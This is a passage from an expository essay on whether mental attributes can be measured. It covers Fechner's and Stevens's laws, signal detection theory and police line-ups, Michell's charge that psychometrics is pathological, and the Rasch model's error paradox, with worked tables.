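The constant *a* depends on the choice of numbers, while the exponent *b* depends on the sense. For loudness, *b* is about 0.3, so a sound needs ten times the intensity to seem twice as loud. For the apparent length of a line, it is about 1. For electric shock, it is about 3.5, so doubling the current makes the shock feel roughly eleven times as strong.

The two laws give different numbers for the same four tones:

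| Intensity | Loudness by Fechner's law | Loudness by Stevens's law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 2 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 8 |

Both laws put the tones in the same order. Fechner's law implies that the last tenfold increase in intensity adds as much loudness as the one before it, while Stevens's law implies that it adds twice as much. They disagree because Fechner assumed that equal ratios of intensity produce equal differences in sensation, whereas Stevens assumed that they produce equal ratios of sensation. If Stevens is right and *k* is 0.1, each just noticeable difference makes a tone about 3 per cent louder, so the steps that Fechner assumed to be equal get bigger as the tone gets louder.

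Stevens also asked people to match sensations from different senses, for example by adjusting a light until it seemed as bright as a tone was loud. If both senses follow power laws, the matching intensities should also follow one, with an exponent equal to the ratio of the two senses' exponents. The results fit this prediction fairly well, which suggests that people were not choosing their numbers haphazardly. But the matches do not show that Stevens was right and Fechner wrong, because two logarithmic laws also predict a power law here. In the table, each number in the last column is 2 raised to the power of the number beside it, so a listener who reported differences in loudness as if they were ratios could turn Fechner's numbers into Stevens's.

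### The Ferguson Committee and the sone

Scientists had already disagreed about what measurement was when they argued over an earlier scale of Stevens's. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science set up a committee of physicists and psychologists to consider whether it was possible to measure sensations. The physicist Allan Ferguson chaired the committee, which published its final report in 1940. Much of the argument concerned the sone scale of loudness, which Stevens and Hallowell Davis had presented in 1938. One sone is the loudness of a 1,000-hertz tone that is 40 decibels above the faintest audible one. Experimenters built the scale partly by asking listeners to adjust a second tone until it sounded half as loud as the first. A tone of 4 sones is therefore supposed to sound twice as loud as a tone of 2.

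Norman Campbell, a physicist on the committee, asked what corresponded to addition. To measure length directly, one can lay rods end to end and check that the combined lengths behave like sums, but sensations of loudness cannot be combined this way. Combining the sources of the sounds does not help, because two identical vacuum cleaners produce twice the intensity of one but, by Stevens's later law, sound only about 23 per cent louder. Physicists measure some attributes, such as density, through laws that connect them to other quantities. Campbell thought that psychologists had found no regularities universal enough to count as such laws, and had shown only that people could put sensations in order. J. Guild went further. *Norman Campbell's Theory of Fundamental Measurement* quotes his remark that calling the psychologists' methods measurement "merely debases the coinage of verbal intercourse".

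The committee never reached agreement. Stevens replied in 1946, in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, that the real issue was the meaning of "measurement". Adapting a phrase of Campbell's, he defined it as the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules. Under this definition, adding rods is only one such rule. A different rule might justify a ratio scale if it let experimenters tell when two ratios were equal, and Stevens thought judgements of half and double loudness could do this.

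The reply directs attention to what each procedure can support, and it allows for useful scales that do not depend on physically combining anything. But the definition permits far too much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stevens accepted any consistent, non-random assignment of numbers as measurement in the broad sense. By that standard, a teacher could count the letters in each pupil's surname and call the total a reading score. The rule is consistent and the results are repeatable, but they have nothing to do with reading.

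Stevens also expected a useful scale to rest on matching, as when listeners match one sensation to another, and to capture regularities in the results. For example, he found that ratio scales for the loudness, volume and density of sounds gave a simple formula, loudness = volume × density, where volume means how large a sound seems. But replacing all three numbers with their logarithms gives an equally simple formula, log loudness = log volume + log density. The simplicity of the first formula therefore does not prove that the sensations have ratios.

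The definition also does not show that a listener who says "half as loud" has halved anything. Drawing on the mathematician Otto Hölder, Michell (1997) sets out the conditions an attribute must meet to be a continuous quantity. One is that any two different magnitudes must differ by a third magnitude of the same attribute. If one tone has a loudness of 8 sones and another of 5, there must be a loudness of 3 sones that makes up the difference, and no rule for assigning numerals can ensure that there is.

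Defining loudness in sones as whatever the halving procedure yields would avoid the problem, but then it would make no sense to ask whether the results were accurate, because the procedure could never be wrong. Stevens seems not to have gone that far, because he was willing to improve a definition in light of new experiments.

### Telling rival theories apart

Two theories can predict the same direction for an effect but different sizes, so an experimenter who ignores the size cannot choose between them. This is the best modern argument for the imperative, and it does not depend on any particular definition of measurement.

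Signal detection theory, which grew partly out of work on radar, is a good example. Suppose a woman studies 100 words, then sees them mixed with 100 new ones and has to say whether each word is old or new. In a second session, with different words, the experimenter fines her every time she calls a new word old.

| | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Old words she calls old (hits) | 84 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
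| New words she calls old (false alarms) | 31 of 100 | 7 of 100 |
| Correct answers | 153 of 200 | 143 of 200 |
| Hits ÷ false alarms | 2.7 | 7.1 |
| d-prime | 1.49 | 1.48 |

Her memory seems to have got worse if we count correct answers, and much better if we divide hits by false alarms. Signal detection theory offers another explanation. It assumes that every word feels more or less familiar, that old words feel more familiar on average, and that familiarity follows a bell curve of the same width for old and new words. She says "old" whenever the feeling exceeds some cutoff, and the fines make her raise the cutoff. D-prime is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

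d-prime = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. Half of the curve lies below its centre, so *z*(0.50) is 0, and 84 per cent lies below a point 0.99 standard deviations above it, so *z*(0.84) is 0.99. D-prime is 0.99 − (−0.50), or 1.49, for the first session and 0 − (−1.48), or 1.48, for the second, so her ability to tell old words from new ones has hardly changed.

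Threshold theory, an older rival, holds that she either recognizes an old word with certainty or guesses. In the first session she said "old" to 31 per cent of the new words, so she must have guessed "old" that often. To reach 84 hits, she must have recognized about 77 of the old words and guessed correctly on 31 per cent of the remaining 23. In the second session she guessed "old" only 7 per cent of the time, but she should still have recognized about 77 words, so the theory predicts about 78 hits. Signal detection theory predicts about 51. Both theories predict fewer hits as she becomes more cautious, so only the predicted number of hits distinguishes them.

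When Wilson Tanner and John Swets ran experiments on faint flashes of light in the 1950s, their results fitted signal detection theory better than this threshold theory. More flexible threshold theories still compete with it in research on memory. Signal detection theory also makes predictions about tasks an observer has not yet tried. For example, it predicts that the same woman, shown pairs of one old and one new word, would pick the old word about 85 per cent of the time. Pedersen and colleagues think such successes, in many areas of psychology, validate the theory's measures of discriminability and response bias, which they classify as ratio scales.

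These successes don't prove that familiarity itself is a quantity. If we stretched the scale of familiarity unevenly without changing the order of the words, every word above her cutoff would stay above it, and her hits and false alarms would be the same. D-prime measures how well she separates old words from new ones, not how much familiarity any one word produces.

### Police line-ups

The "probative value" that misled researchers on police line-ups was a ratio of correct to false identifications, much like the ratio of hits to false alarms in the woman's memory test. It has the same fault, because it can rise when witnesses merely become more cautious. Here are some invented figures:

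| | Side by side | One after another |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty suspects identified | 60 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| Innocent suspects identified | 12 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
| Ratio | 5 | 7.5 |
| d-prime | 1.43 | 1.43 |

The ratio of correct to false identifications is higher when witnesses see suspects one after another than when they see them side by side, although witnesses distinguish the guilty from the innocent equally well under both procedures. A police force could reduce false identifications in a side-by-side line-up by telling witnesses to choose only if they are sure. Interviews or other qualitative methods might suggest that witnesses are more cautious when they see suspects one after another, but researchers need counts to find out whether caution explains the whole difference.

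In 2012 Laura Mickes, Heather Flowe and John Wixted used witnesses' confidence to compare side-by-side line-ups with sequential ones. They counted correct and false identifications first among the most confident witnesses and then among progressively less confident ones. The resulting curve for each procedure showed how many correct identifications it produced at each rate of false ones. Side-by-side line-ups did as well as sequential ones or better.

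The result also bears on two theories of how witnesses choose. In 1985, Roderick Lindsay and Gary Wells proposed that people who see all the faces together tend to pick whoever looks most like the culprit, even if the likeness is poor. If so, sequential line-ups should help witnesses tell the guilty from the innocent. Wixted and Mickes later suggested that seeing the faces together helps people ignore shared features, such as a beard mentioned in the description, in which case side-by-side line-ups should do better. The curves fit the second theory better, whereas the old ratio had seemed to support the first.

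Some researchers, including Wells, object that this kind of analysis does not suit line-ups, because a witness can also pick a filler, someone the police know is innocent. In 2014 a committee of the US National Research Council preferred the curves to the ratio but endorsed neither procedure. The claim that sequential line-ups are superior has therefore lost its main support, but it is less certain that side-by-side line-ups are better.

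Probative value was already a number, so the researchers who relied on it had done what Thomson asked. Their successors improved on it by starting from a theory of how witnesses decide. Comparing the curves does not require a unit of memory. If one procedure yields more correct identifications than the other at every rate of false identifications, it is better at telling the guilty from the innocent, whether or not a witness's sense of recognition can be measured in equal units.

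## The case that mental attributes have not been shown to be quantities

Mental testers usually assume that what they study can be measured in units. Many of their theories treat a test score as a weighted sum of several abilities, which makes sense only if one can multiply and add amounts of ability. Joel Michell has argued since 1990 that psychologists have never seriously tested whether this is possible.

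Michell holds that whether an attribute is a quantity is a question of fact. Lengths can be added, but kinship relations and grammatical structures can't, and we can find out only by investigation which of them reading ability resembles. In *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics* (2000), he therefore divides quantification into two tasks. The scientific task is to find a situation whose outcome depends on whether the attribute is a quantity. The instrumental task is to devise a procedure for estimating how much of it someone has. Michell thinks psychometricians went straight to the instrumental task, and he found almost nothing about the scientific one in their journals, textbooks and courses.

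### Pathological science

Michell calls psychometrics a pathological science. Scientists often accept a hypothesis before anyone has tested it, perhaps because nobody yet knows how. In his view, this becomes pathological only when the mainstream of a discipline also ignores or disguises the lack of a test. Adapting the philosopher Susan Haack's comparison of science to a crossword, he says psychometricians have written "quantitative" in the first 12-letter space and pasted their own clue over the original.

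Michell argues that Stevens's broad definition of measurement lets psychometricians claim to measure an attribute without asking about its structure. He also accuses them of using Stevens's classification of scales backwards, by inferring an attribute's structure from the transformations they apply to its numbers. The structure should determine which transformations lose no information. *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008) describes psychometricians who argued that test scores must form an interval scale because testers routinely multiply them and add constants. But a teacher who converts the grades poor, fair and good from 1, 2 and 3 to 60, 70 and 80 has not shown that the grades are equally spaced.

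Michell blames this neglect on psychologists' interest in prestige and money, though he does not accuse anyone of deliberate deception. In the seventeenth century, Descartes assigned everything measurable to matter and left the mind outside quantitative science. Nineteenth-century psychologists who wanted a place among the sciences therefore had a strong motive to claim that they could measure the mind. After the Second World War, governments spent far more on research, and psychologists competing for grants had a motive to look as rigorous as physicists. Test publishers also gained from advertising their products as measuring instruments.

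The charge of neglect doesn't depend on this history. The hypothesis would be just as untested if psychometricians had ignored the question only because it was difficult, or because a ranking was enough for their purposes. In *A definition made to measure* (2009), Michell himself names an exception, crediting the psychologist Reese with trying, almost alone in his generation, to defend psychological measurement by experiment.

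In Michell's view, psychometricians would escape the charge if they merely said openly that they were assuming mental attributes are quantities for now, and that someone needed to investigate the assumption. Some psychometricians reply that they already test it whenever they check their data against an item response model, which predicts correct answers from a person's ability and an item's difficulty. Michell thinks a good fit is weak evidence, partly because test makers discard the items that don't fit.

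### Order and quantity

Hölder published his conditions for a continuous quantity in 1901, and Michell presents them alongside the weaker conditions for order alone. In the table, a level is a particular degree of an attribute, such as a length of three metres.

| Condition | Needed for order | Needed for quantity |
|---|---|---|
| If A exceeds B and B exceeds C, then A exceeds C | Yes | Yes |
| If A exceeds B, then B does not exceed A | Yes | Yes |
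| Of any two different levels, one exceeds the other | Yes | Yes |
| The larger of two levels equals the smaller plus some third level | No | Yes |
| A sum exceeds each of the levels that make it up | No | Yes |
| Adding levels in a different order or grouping gives the same sum | No | Yes |
| Any two levels have a sum, which is also a level | No | Yes |
| For every level there is a smaller one | No | Yes |
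| The levels form a series without gaps | No | Yes |

An attribute can meet the conditions for order but fail the other conditions for quantity. In *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders* (2012), Michell takes an example from Kant. The concepts human, primate, mammal, vertebrate and animal run from the most specific to the least. If specificity were a quantity, the specificity of "primate" would equal that of "mammal" plus some third level of specificity. But we get from "mammal" to "primate" by adding features such as grasping hands, and from "vertebrate" to "mammal" by adding different features, such as hair and milk. Neither addition is larger than the other, nor are they equal.

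We could number the five concepts from 1 to 5, but the numbers would change if someone inserted "ape" between "human" and "primate". We could also count the species that each concept covers. This count is a real quantity and puts the concepts in the same order, but it is a different attribute from the set of features Kant meant.

Michell also works out how much of a quantity's structure comes from order alone. Suppose we know only that Anna is taller than Ben, Ben is taller than Cleo, and Cleo is taller than Dan. Then the ratio of Anna's height to Dan's must be greater than the ratio of Ben's to Cleo's. But we can't tell from the ranking whether the ratio of Anna's height to Ben's is greater than the ratio of Cleo's to Dan's without measuring them. Michell argues that comparisons between ratios divide equally into these two kinds, so that "order is half of quantity". Only comparisons that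 the ranking doesn't settle can provide evidence of the other half.

Michell thinks favourable data would not be enough, because psychologists also need a theory of what the units are. Jean Piaget's theory of child development gives reasons why one task should be harder than another, but Michell knows of no theory that explains what would make one task require exactly twice as much ability as another.

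### The quantity objection

Doubts of this kind are much older than psychology. Medieval followers of Aristotle pointed out that two warm bodies in contact do not make a greater heat, whereas two rods end to end make a greater length. The philosopher John Duns Scotus argued that qualities nevertheless increase by the addition of like parts, and from the fourteenth century scholars came to treat every quality with degrees as if it were measurable. This helped later scientists think about temperature and velocity. According to Michell, it also left them expecting everything with degrees to be measurable.

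When Fechner claimed to measure sensations, the French mathematician Jules Tannery objected that their degrees were not homogeneous, meaning all of one kind. A metre added to ten metres is the same as a metre added to a hundred. But if an object in your hand gets steadily hotter, the feeling of warmth eventually becomes pain, which is a different kind of feeling. Von Kries thought it made no sense to say that one pain was exactly ten times as strong as another. He compared trying to equate two increases in sensation to trying to work out what length is equal to a second. In 1921 Boring named this the quantity objection, though he did not accept it.

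Alfred Binet, who constructed the first intelligence scale, wrote in 1905 that it did not measure intelligence as one measures a length, but gave "a hierarchy among diverse intelligences". Lewis Terman, who adapted the scale for American use, underlined that phrase in his copy and wrote "meaning?" beside it. Michell thinks Binet had Tannery's argument in mind, although he admits he has no direct evidence. Binet added that for practical purposes the ranking was equivalent to a measure. Michell agrees that most practical decisions need only a ranking, but a psychologist who averages scores or compares gains needs more.

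In *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, Larroulet Philippi distinguishes four versions of the objection, which he calls extensiveness, conceivability, homogeneity and causal bases.

Extensiveness is too strict a test of whether an attribute is a quantity. It requires the amount in a whole to be the sum of the amounts in its parts, as a loaf's mass is the sum of the masses of its slices. Boring applied this test when he summarized the objection as the complaint that a strong sensation does not contain weaker ones. Temperature is a quantity but fails the test. If you pour half the water out of a glass at 20 °C, the remaining half is still at 20 °C. Density fails it too. The degrees of a quantity must add up, but they need not do so when objects are combined. A rise of ten degrees consists of ten rises of one degree, even though two glasses of water at 5 °C do not make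 one at 10 °C.

Tannery also appealed to causal bases when he argued that warmth and pain differ in kind because they involve different nerves. But the same attribute can have different causal bases in different things. Some objects are fragile because their atoms are irregularly arranged, and others because the bonds between their molecules are weak. One animal may be fitter because it has longer legs, and another because it sees better. Biologists still quantify fitness, for example by counting offspring.

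Von Kries appealed to conceivability, saying that we cannot even imagine sensations adding up. Fechner evidently could, so von Kries needed an argument that Fechner was wrong to do so. Homogeneity might supply one, since it is hard to deny that we can compare the sizes of increases only if they are of the same kind. Larroulet Philippi finds no counterexample to this requirement, but he objects that nobody had explained what counts as the same kind. Tannery thought that the sensations between mild warmth and pain also differ in kind, though less than those two do, and he did not say how much difference would rule out measurement.

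### Differences that differ in kind

In his later work, Michell defines homogeneity more exactly. He also goes beyond his charge of neglect to argue that mental attributes probably are not quantities, because the differences between their degrees differ in kind.

Larroulet Philippi illustrates the idea with depression. Suppose Beth is more depressed than Carl because she is more vulnerable to anxiety, and Alan is more depressed than Beth because he is more prone to suicidal thoughts. Then neither difference would be larger than the other, and they would not be the same size either. A better questionnaire would not help us compare them, because there would be no fact about how their sizes compare.

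Michell's detailed example is a scale of how independently elderly people can live, based on twelve abilities that include climbing stairs, bathing, walking and dressing. Someone who can do everything another person can, plus at least one more thing, is more independent. But losing the ability to climb stairs is a different kind of loss from losing the ability to bathe. Michell denies that, beyond these abilities, there is something called independence that each person has a certain amount of. He thinks the same is true of mathematical ability, because the knowledge that separates an easy problem from a moderate one differs from the knowledge that separates a moderate problem from a hard one.

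Michell denies that the same argument rules out temperature. Heating turns ice into water and water into steam, but he regards these as changes in the substance, not in its temperature. Other substances melt and boil at quite different temperatures, so the change of state must also depend on something besides temperature.

If Michell is right about ability, a teaching method that helps weak pupils might do nothing for strong ones, and a school report should list what a pupil can do instead of giving a score. But a method that works only at some levels of ability would be weak evidence for his view. Heating a pan of water raises its temperature only until the water boils, yet temperature still has units. In some passages Michell says that attributes like ability are merely ordinal, and in others that this is only the most plausible view for now.

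### Effects and causes

Larroulet Philippi objects that Michell's account does not even make independence an ordinal attribute. Suppose one man can climb stairs but not bathe, and another can bathe but not climb stairs. If independence is just the set of things a person can do, neither man is more independent, and they are not equally independent either. People typically lose these abilities in much the same order, which limits the problem for Michell's example. The problem is more serious for mathematics, where a pupil who solves fewer problems than a classmate often solves some that the classmate can't.

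His main reply is that Michell takes the measurand to be the collection of abilities on the list, while many psychometricians take it to be an underlying cause of those abilities. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl described a construct as a postulated attribute that test performance reflects. On this view, anxiety and suicidal thoughts might be effects of a single condition, and amounts of the condition might be comparable even though its effects are not. Michell's defence of temperature relies on a similar distinction between the temperature of water and whether it is frozen or boiling.

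The reply shows that Michell has not ruled out mental quantities, but postulating a hidden cause is not evidence that one exists. Michell complains that psychometricians define mathematical ability as whatever causes mathematical behaviour, without explaining how a uniform attribute could produce such varied knowledge and skills. Larroulet Philippi agrees that optimists have work to do. They need to describe the postulated quantity in enough detail that a test could prove them wrong.

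He takes his model from the study of earthquakes. Before the 1930s, seismologists mostly graded earthquakes by a mixture of effects, such as panic, fallen plaster and cracked ground. These scales resembled a modern depression questionnaire, and Michell's argument would have applied equally to them. In 1935 Charles Richter provisionally treated an earthquake's magnitude as whatever makes one earthquake leave a larger trace than another on a particular kind of seismometer when other influences are the same. Richter corrected for distance and used only earthquakes in Southern California to keep the type of ground and other conditions roughly constant.

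This definition implied predictions that could have failed. Seismometers in different places should give the same earthquake the same magnitude. If one earthquake leaves a trace ten times as large as another's at a distance of 100 kilometres, its trace should also be ten times as large at 300 kilometres. The definition passed these tests. Richter and Beno Gutenberg then extended the idea to other regions and instruments, which exposed faults in the magnitude scales and led to better ones.

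Some psychologists have tried something similar. The Lexile programme for measuring reading calculates a text's difficulty from the length of its sentences and the rarity of its words. Researchers can then check whether they get the same estimate of a pupil's ability from easy and hard texts. Larroulet Philippi does not claim that the programme has succeeded, and he thinks such efforts are exceptional. The critics he cites say that researchers more often apply a ready-made statistical model whatever the subject and never use the results to revise a theory. If the critics are right, the optimists have a good answer to Michell's claim that mental attributes are not quantities, but not yet to his complaint that nobody has shown that they are.

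### Trendler's argument from control

Günter Trendler is more pessimistic. In 2009 he argued that psychologists will never be able to control conditions well enough to carry out the experiments that would reveal quantities.

Physicists also had to create conditions in which they could change one thing and keep the rest constant. When Georg Ohm studied electric currents in the 1820s, his batteries were so unsteady that he could not find a reliable law. He replaced them with a pair of metals joined at two points, with one joint kept in boiling water and the other in ice. The steady temperatures gave him a steady source, so he could change the length of a wire and attribute the change in current to the wire alone. A psychologist who wants to double a person's anxiety while keeping everything else constant has no equivalent method. The person's mood and attention also vary, and answering one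 question can change how they answer the next.

*The cat came back* (2012), a reply by Keith Markus and Denny Borsboom, argues that Trendler confuses what must be true with what someone must know. Temperature, for example, was a quantity long before anyone could keep it steady. They add that his argument would rule out qualitative claims about the mind too, presumably because a psychologist who says that someone has become more anxious also needs to separate anxiety from everything else that has changed. The distinction between truth and knowledge leaves open the possibility that mental quantities exist, but it is less help to a psychologist who wants to measure one and so needs some way of knowing that it is a quantity.

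The statistician Andrew Gelman discussed the dispute in *Controversies in the theory of measurement in mathematical psychology* (2019). He could not follow all the technical details, but suspected that Trendler might have a point, because two of his critics had concentrated on sample sizes and said little about better measurement. One reader objected that Trendler seemed to require equal abilities to produce equal scores every time. By that standard nobody could measure anything, since even Ohm's needle never came to rest in exactly the same place twice. The objection is fair for random error, which averaging reduces, but averaging doesn't help with a disturbance that changes whenever the experimenter tries to change the attribute.

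Michell also rejects Trendler's conclusion. In *Conjoint measurement underdone* (2019), he maintains that psychologists can investigate the structure of mental attributes through conjoint measurement, which infers quantity from how two attributes jointly order a third. Trendler considers this method useless in practice and would rely instead on derived measurement, as when physicists obtain density from mass and volume. In *Farewell to Conjoint Measurement* (2011), an online exchange with Trendler, the psychometrician Andrew Kyngdon questioned derived measurement too, asking where psychology's counterparts of length, time and mass were.

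Research on colour vision suggests that Trendler's claim about control is too sweeping. In the nineteenth century, physicists asked observers to adjust a mixture of three coloured lights until it looked the same as another light. They found that the matches obey a law of addition. If light A matches light B, and light C matches light D, then A and C together match B and D together, at least under ordinary viewing conditions. Experimenters can evidently control perception well enough to find quantitative laws. However, these experiments add amounts of light, so they don't show that the sensation of redness has units. They also give little reason to expect similar control over depression, which nobody can raise and lower at will in a laboratory.

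Kyngdon later claimed that psychologists may already have achieved measurement. Trendler focused on this claim in *Measurement in psychology*, his rejoinder to his critics, because it would defeat every version of the quantity objection if it were correct.

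## The case that quantities are established by models and instruments

Like Kyngdon, many psychometricians think that psychologists can establish mental quantities without first proving that they exist. A researcher can assume that reading ability is a quantity, work out how pupils should then answer test items, and revise the assumption if they answer differently. Optimists point out that physicists built the first thermometers without proof that temperature was a quantity. They reached a justified scale by using instruments and theories to correct each other.

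### The Rasch and Guttman models

In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a model of how people answer test items. If *a* is a person's ability and *d* is an item's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is:

*P* = *e*ᵃ⁻ᵈ ÷ (1 + *e*ᵃ⁻ᵈ)

Here *e* is a mathematical constant, about 2.718. A pupil whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of success. If her ability is one unit above the difficulty, her chance is 2.718 ÷ 3.718, or 73 per cent.

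Dividing the chance of success by the chance of failure gives the odds, which in this model are simply *e*ᵃ⁻ᵈ. Each extra unit of ability therefore multiplies the odds by 2.718, whatever the item. Suppose Anna's ability is 2 and Ben's is 1:

| Difficulty of item | Anna's chance | Ben's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 73% |
| 1 | 73% | 50% |
| 3 | 27% | 12% |

Anna's lead over Ben in percentage points varies from item to item, but under the model her odds of success are always 2.718 times his. If she did much better than Ben on hard items and no better on easy ones, the model would be wrong about the two of them. Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change anyone's chance of success, so the zero point is arbitrary, as it is on the Celsius scale.

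Louis Guttman had described a stricter pattern in 1944. On a Guttman scale, anyone who answers an item correctly also answers every easier item correctly. High-jump bars set at different heights form such a scale for perfectly consistent jumpers. Three bars allow eight combinations of successes and failures, but a consistent jumper can produce only four: clearing none, the lowest, the lowest two or all three. We can therefore infer from a score of 2 which two bars the jumper cleared, but not whether the third bar was one centimetre higher than the second or fifty. The results give only the order of the jumpers and the bars. Real test takers make slips and lucky guesses, and few if any psychological tests fit the pattern. The Rasch model allows for slips and guesses by predicting the probability of a correct answer instead of the answer itself.

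### What a good fit tests

Some of Rasch's followers claim more for his model than he did. *Observations are Always Ordinal; Measurements, however, Must be Interval* claims that the model is both necessary and sufficient for turning ordinal counts into linear measures. But Rasch warned in 1961 that replacing observations with quantitative parameters does not guarantee an interval scale, or even an order.

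In *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological* (2004), Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh offer a more modest defence, which answers Michell's charge that psychometricians never test whether mental attributes are quantities. They concede the charge for classical test theory, the older approach to mental testing. That theory defines a person's true score as the average the person would get over endless independent repetitions of the test. Any test has such an average, so no result could count against the theory. Item response models, by contrast, predict patterns of answers, and psychometricians regularly reject models whose predictions fail.

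When the Rasch model fails, the reason may be that ability is not a quantity, that the test depends on two abilities instead of one, that the chance of success rises with ability along a different curve, or that the items are badly worded. Borsboom and Mellenbergh conclude that psychometricians test the hypothesis that ability is a quantity jointly with assumptions about the number of abilities, the shape of the curve and the quality of the items. They consider this normal, since according to the Quine–Duhem thesis no scientist ever tests a hypothesis on its own.

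Michell (2004), in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, replies that despite Duhem's point, scientists must still decide which assumption to blame when a prediction fails. If they have good grounds for accepting the other assumptions, they can count the failure against the one that remains. Michell looked at six textbooks on these models and found that they attribute failures to causes such as a second ability, but never raise the possibility that the attribute is not a quantity. If these textbooks are typical, every test formally includes the hypothesis that the attribute is a quantity, but nobody is prepared to give it up.

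A successful test is also weak evidence, because an ordinal attribute can pass it. *Measurement and Mind* (2024) reports a simulation in which a thousand imaginary people answered ten items in a perfect Guttman pattern, and random answers were then mixed in, in steps of 5 per cent. A standard test of fit rejected the Rasch model when up to about 35 per cent of the data was random, but from about 65 per cent upwards the model appeared to fit very well. The good fit cannot have reflected the spacing between the imaginary people's abilities, because a Guttman pattern depends only on the order of those abilities.

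Adding noise improved the fit, which is less strange than it sounds because even coin tosses fit the Rasch model. The model predicts such answers when everyone's ability equals every item's difficulty. A competent psychologist would notice that the test's reliability fell as the random answers increased, but that would show only that the test was noisy, not that its scale lacked equal units.

Even if ability is a quantity, a good fit does not determine which differences in ability are equal. If we write *A* for *e*ᵃ and *D* for *e*ᵈ, Rasch's formula becomes *P* = *A* ÷ (*A* + *D*). Abilities of 0, 1 and 2 are equally spaced on the original scale, but they become 1, 2.7 and 7.4 on the new one. Both formulas give the same chance for every person and item, so no set of answers could fit one better than the other. An optimist can accept this, since both formulas treat ability as a quantity. But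 a school that reports that two pupils made equal gains is relying on one scale rather than the other.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh also argue that a poor fit would not rule out quantity. Intelligence could be a quantity even if one item led some of the cleverest people to think of a more complicated answer than the tester wants. That item might be harder than another for clever people and easier for everyone else. The Rasch model would then be false, although both items would still provide information about intelligence. For a realist, measuring intelligence means finding a level that a person already has, and no particular formula has to hold. This is a reasonable defence of realism, but it makes fitting the Rasch model less important as a test of quantity, because a psychologist who would keep the hypothesis after a poor fit cannot claim much support from a good one.

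### The paradox about error

Michell has another objection, which concerns the random error that these models allow for. Many item response models add a slope, *s*, to Rasch's formula:

*P* = *e*ˢ⁽ᵃ⁻ᵈ⁾ ÷ (1 + *e*ˢ⁽ᵃ⁻ᵈ⁾)

The steeper the slope, the less random error there is in people's answers. The table gives the chances of success for two pupils, one whose ability is 0.2 above an item's difficulty and one whose ability is 2 above it:

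| Slope | Ability 0.2 above difficulty | Ability 2 above difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 88% |
| 5 | 73% | 99.995% |
| 50 | 99.995% | 100%, to dozens of decimal places |

At a slope of 1, a psychologist who knew both pupils' chances of success could calculate from the odds that the second gap is ten times the first. At a slope of 50, both pupils succeed almost every time. With no error, their answers would show only that both abilities exceed the difficulty, and the test would be a Guttman scale. Adding items of intermediate difficulty would rank people more finely but would not show how far apart they are.

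This is odd, because reducing error normally improves a measurement. According to Michell, the models get all their quantitative information from the error. Each answer can be thought of as depending on the pupil's ability plus a random amount, drawn afresh each time, that represents luck and attention. The pupil succeeds if the total exceeds the question's difficulty. The model converts a success rate of 73 per cent into a distance between ability and difficulty by assuming that the random amounts follow a particular curve. Michell objects that psychometricians therefore derive the measures they most want from error, which is what they know least about.

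The psychologist Norman Cliff had the opposite worry. In a passage quoted in *Is Error Fatal to Interval Measurement?*, he says the data contain so much error that he doubts the scales these models produce have equal intervals. The two complaints are compatible, since a model may need some error to produce distances, and real tests contain so much error that nobody can check those distances.

One reply to Michell is that a Guttman scale can arise from a quantity. A perfect two-pan balance shows only which of two objects is heavier, yet weight is a quantity. The paradox therefore doesn't show that ability is merely ordinal. But anyone who doubts that weight is a quantity can test it by putting two objects in one pan and seeing whether they balance a third. Nobody has found a way to combine two pupils' abilities like this.

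Noise can also provide information, and engineers sometimes add it deliberately for this purpose. Suppose a man weighs 70.3 kg and his bathroom scale rounds down to whole kilograms, so it always shows 70. If he holds a different random weight each time, with all values between 0 and 1 kg equally likely, the scale will show 71 in 30 per cent of weighings, and the average reading will be 70.3. This works because he knows how the random weights vary. If most of them were close to 1 kg, the average would be too high. A psychologist is like someone who sees only the readings and has to guess how the random weights vary.

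Sijtsma and Emons (2013), in *Separating models, ideas, and data to avoid a paradox*, argue that the paradox disappears if we distinguish formal models, ideas about how people respond to items, and actual data. The Rasch model includes error by definition, so one could say that a Guttman scale is a different model, not a perfected Rasch model. According to Sijtsma and Emons, Stephen Humphry accepts that the paradox can occur if a procedure is precise enough. His answer is a model that connects a test's slope with its unit of measurement. This makes some sense, because a gap of 0.2 at a slope of 50 gives the same chances as a gap of 10 at a slope of 1. But *The emperor's new measurement model* (2011) objects that Humphry's model is untestable because it is not identified, meaning that different parameter values predict the same answers.

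Kyngdon also objected that the Rasch model does not represent anything observed, because it assigns numbers to probabilities and not to relations among real people and items. Denny Borsboom and Annemarie Zand Scholten (2008) defend the model against this objection in *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics*. They agree that a good fit does not automatically amount to measurement in Kyngdon's sense, but they think it could in principle, depending on what we accept as an observed relation.

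This suggests another answer to Michell. If a pupil's 73 per cent chance of success is a fact about her, then the variation in her answers is part of what we are measuring and not just error. The information would also remain unless error were eliminated entirely, since even at a slope of 50 the weaker pupil in the table would fail about once in 22,000 attempts. But nobody could learn her chances by asking her the same question that often, because she would remember it. Psychologists have to estimate them from other pupils and other items, using the model whose truth is in doubt. Borsboom and Mellenbergh acknowledge that such chances cannot be observed.

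Michell (2014), in *The Rasch paradox, conjoint measurement, and psychometrics*, insists that the paradox is genuine. Even if it is not, his question about evidence still needs an answer, because someone who doubts the assumed shape of the error has no reason to trust the distances. To answer it, psychologists would need to support the distances with something besides the model. Physicists faced a similar problem with thermometers.

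### How temperature acquired a scale

The first instruments for comparing temperatures showed only which of two things was hotter. In the early eighteenth century, Daniel Gabriel Fahrenheit made two thermometers for the Dutch scientist Herman Boerhaave, one filled with mercury and the other with alcohol. *Measurement and Mind*, drawing on the philosopher Hasok Chang, recounts that the two thermometers gave different readings and that Fahrenheit could not at first explain why.

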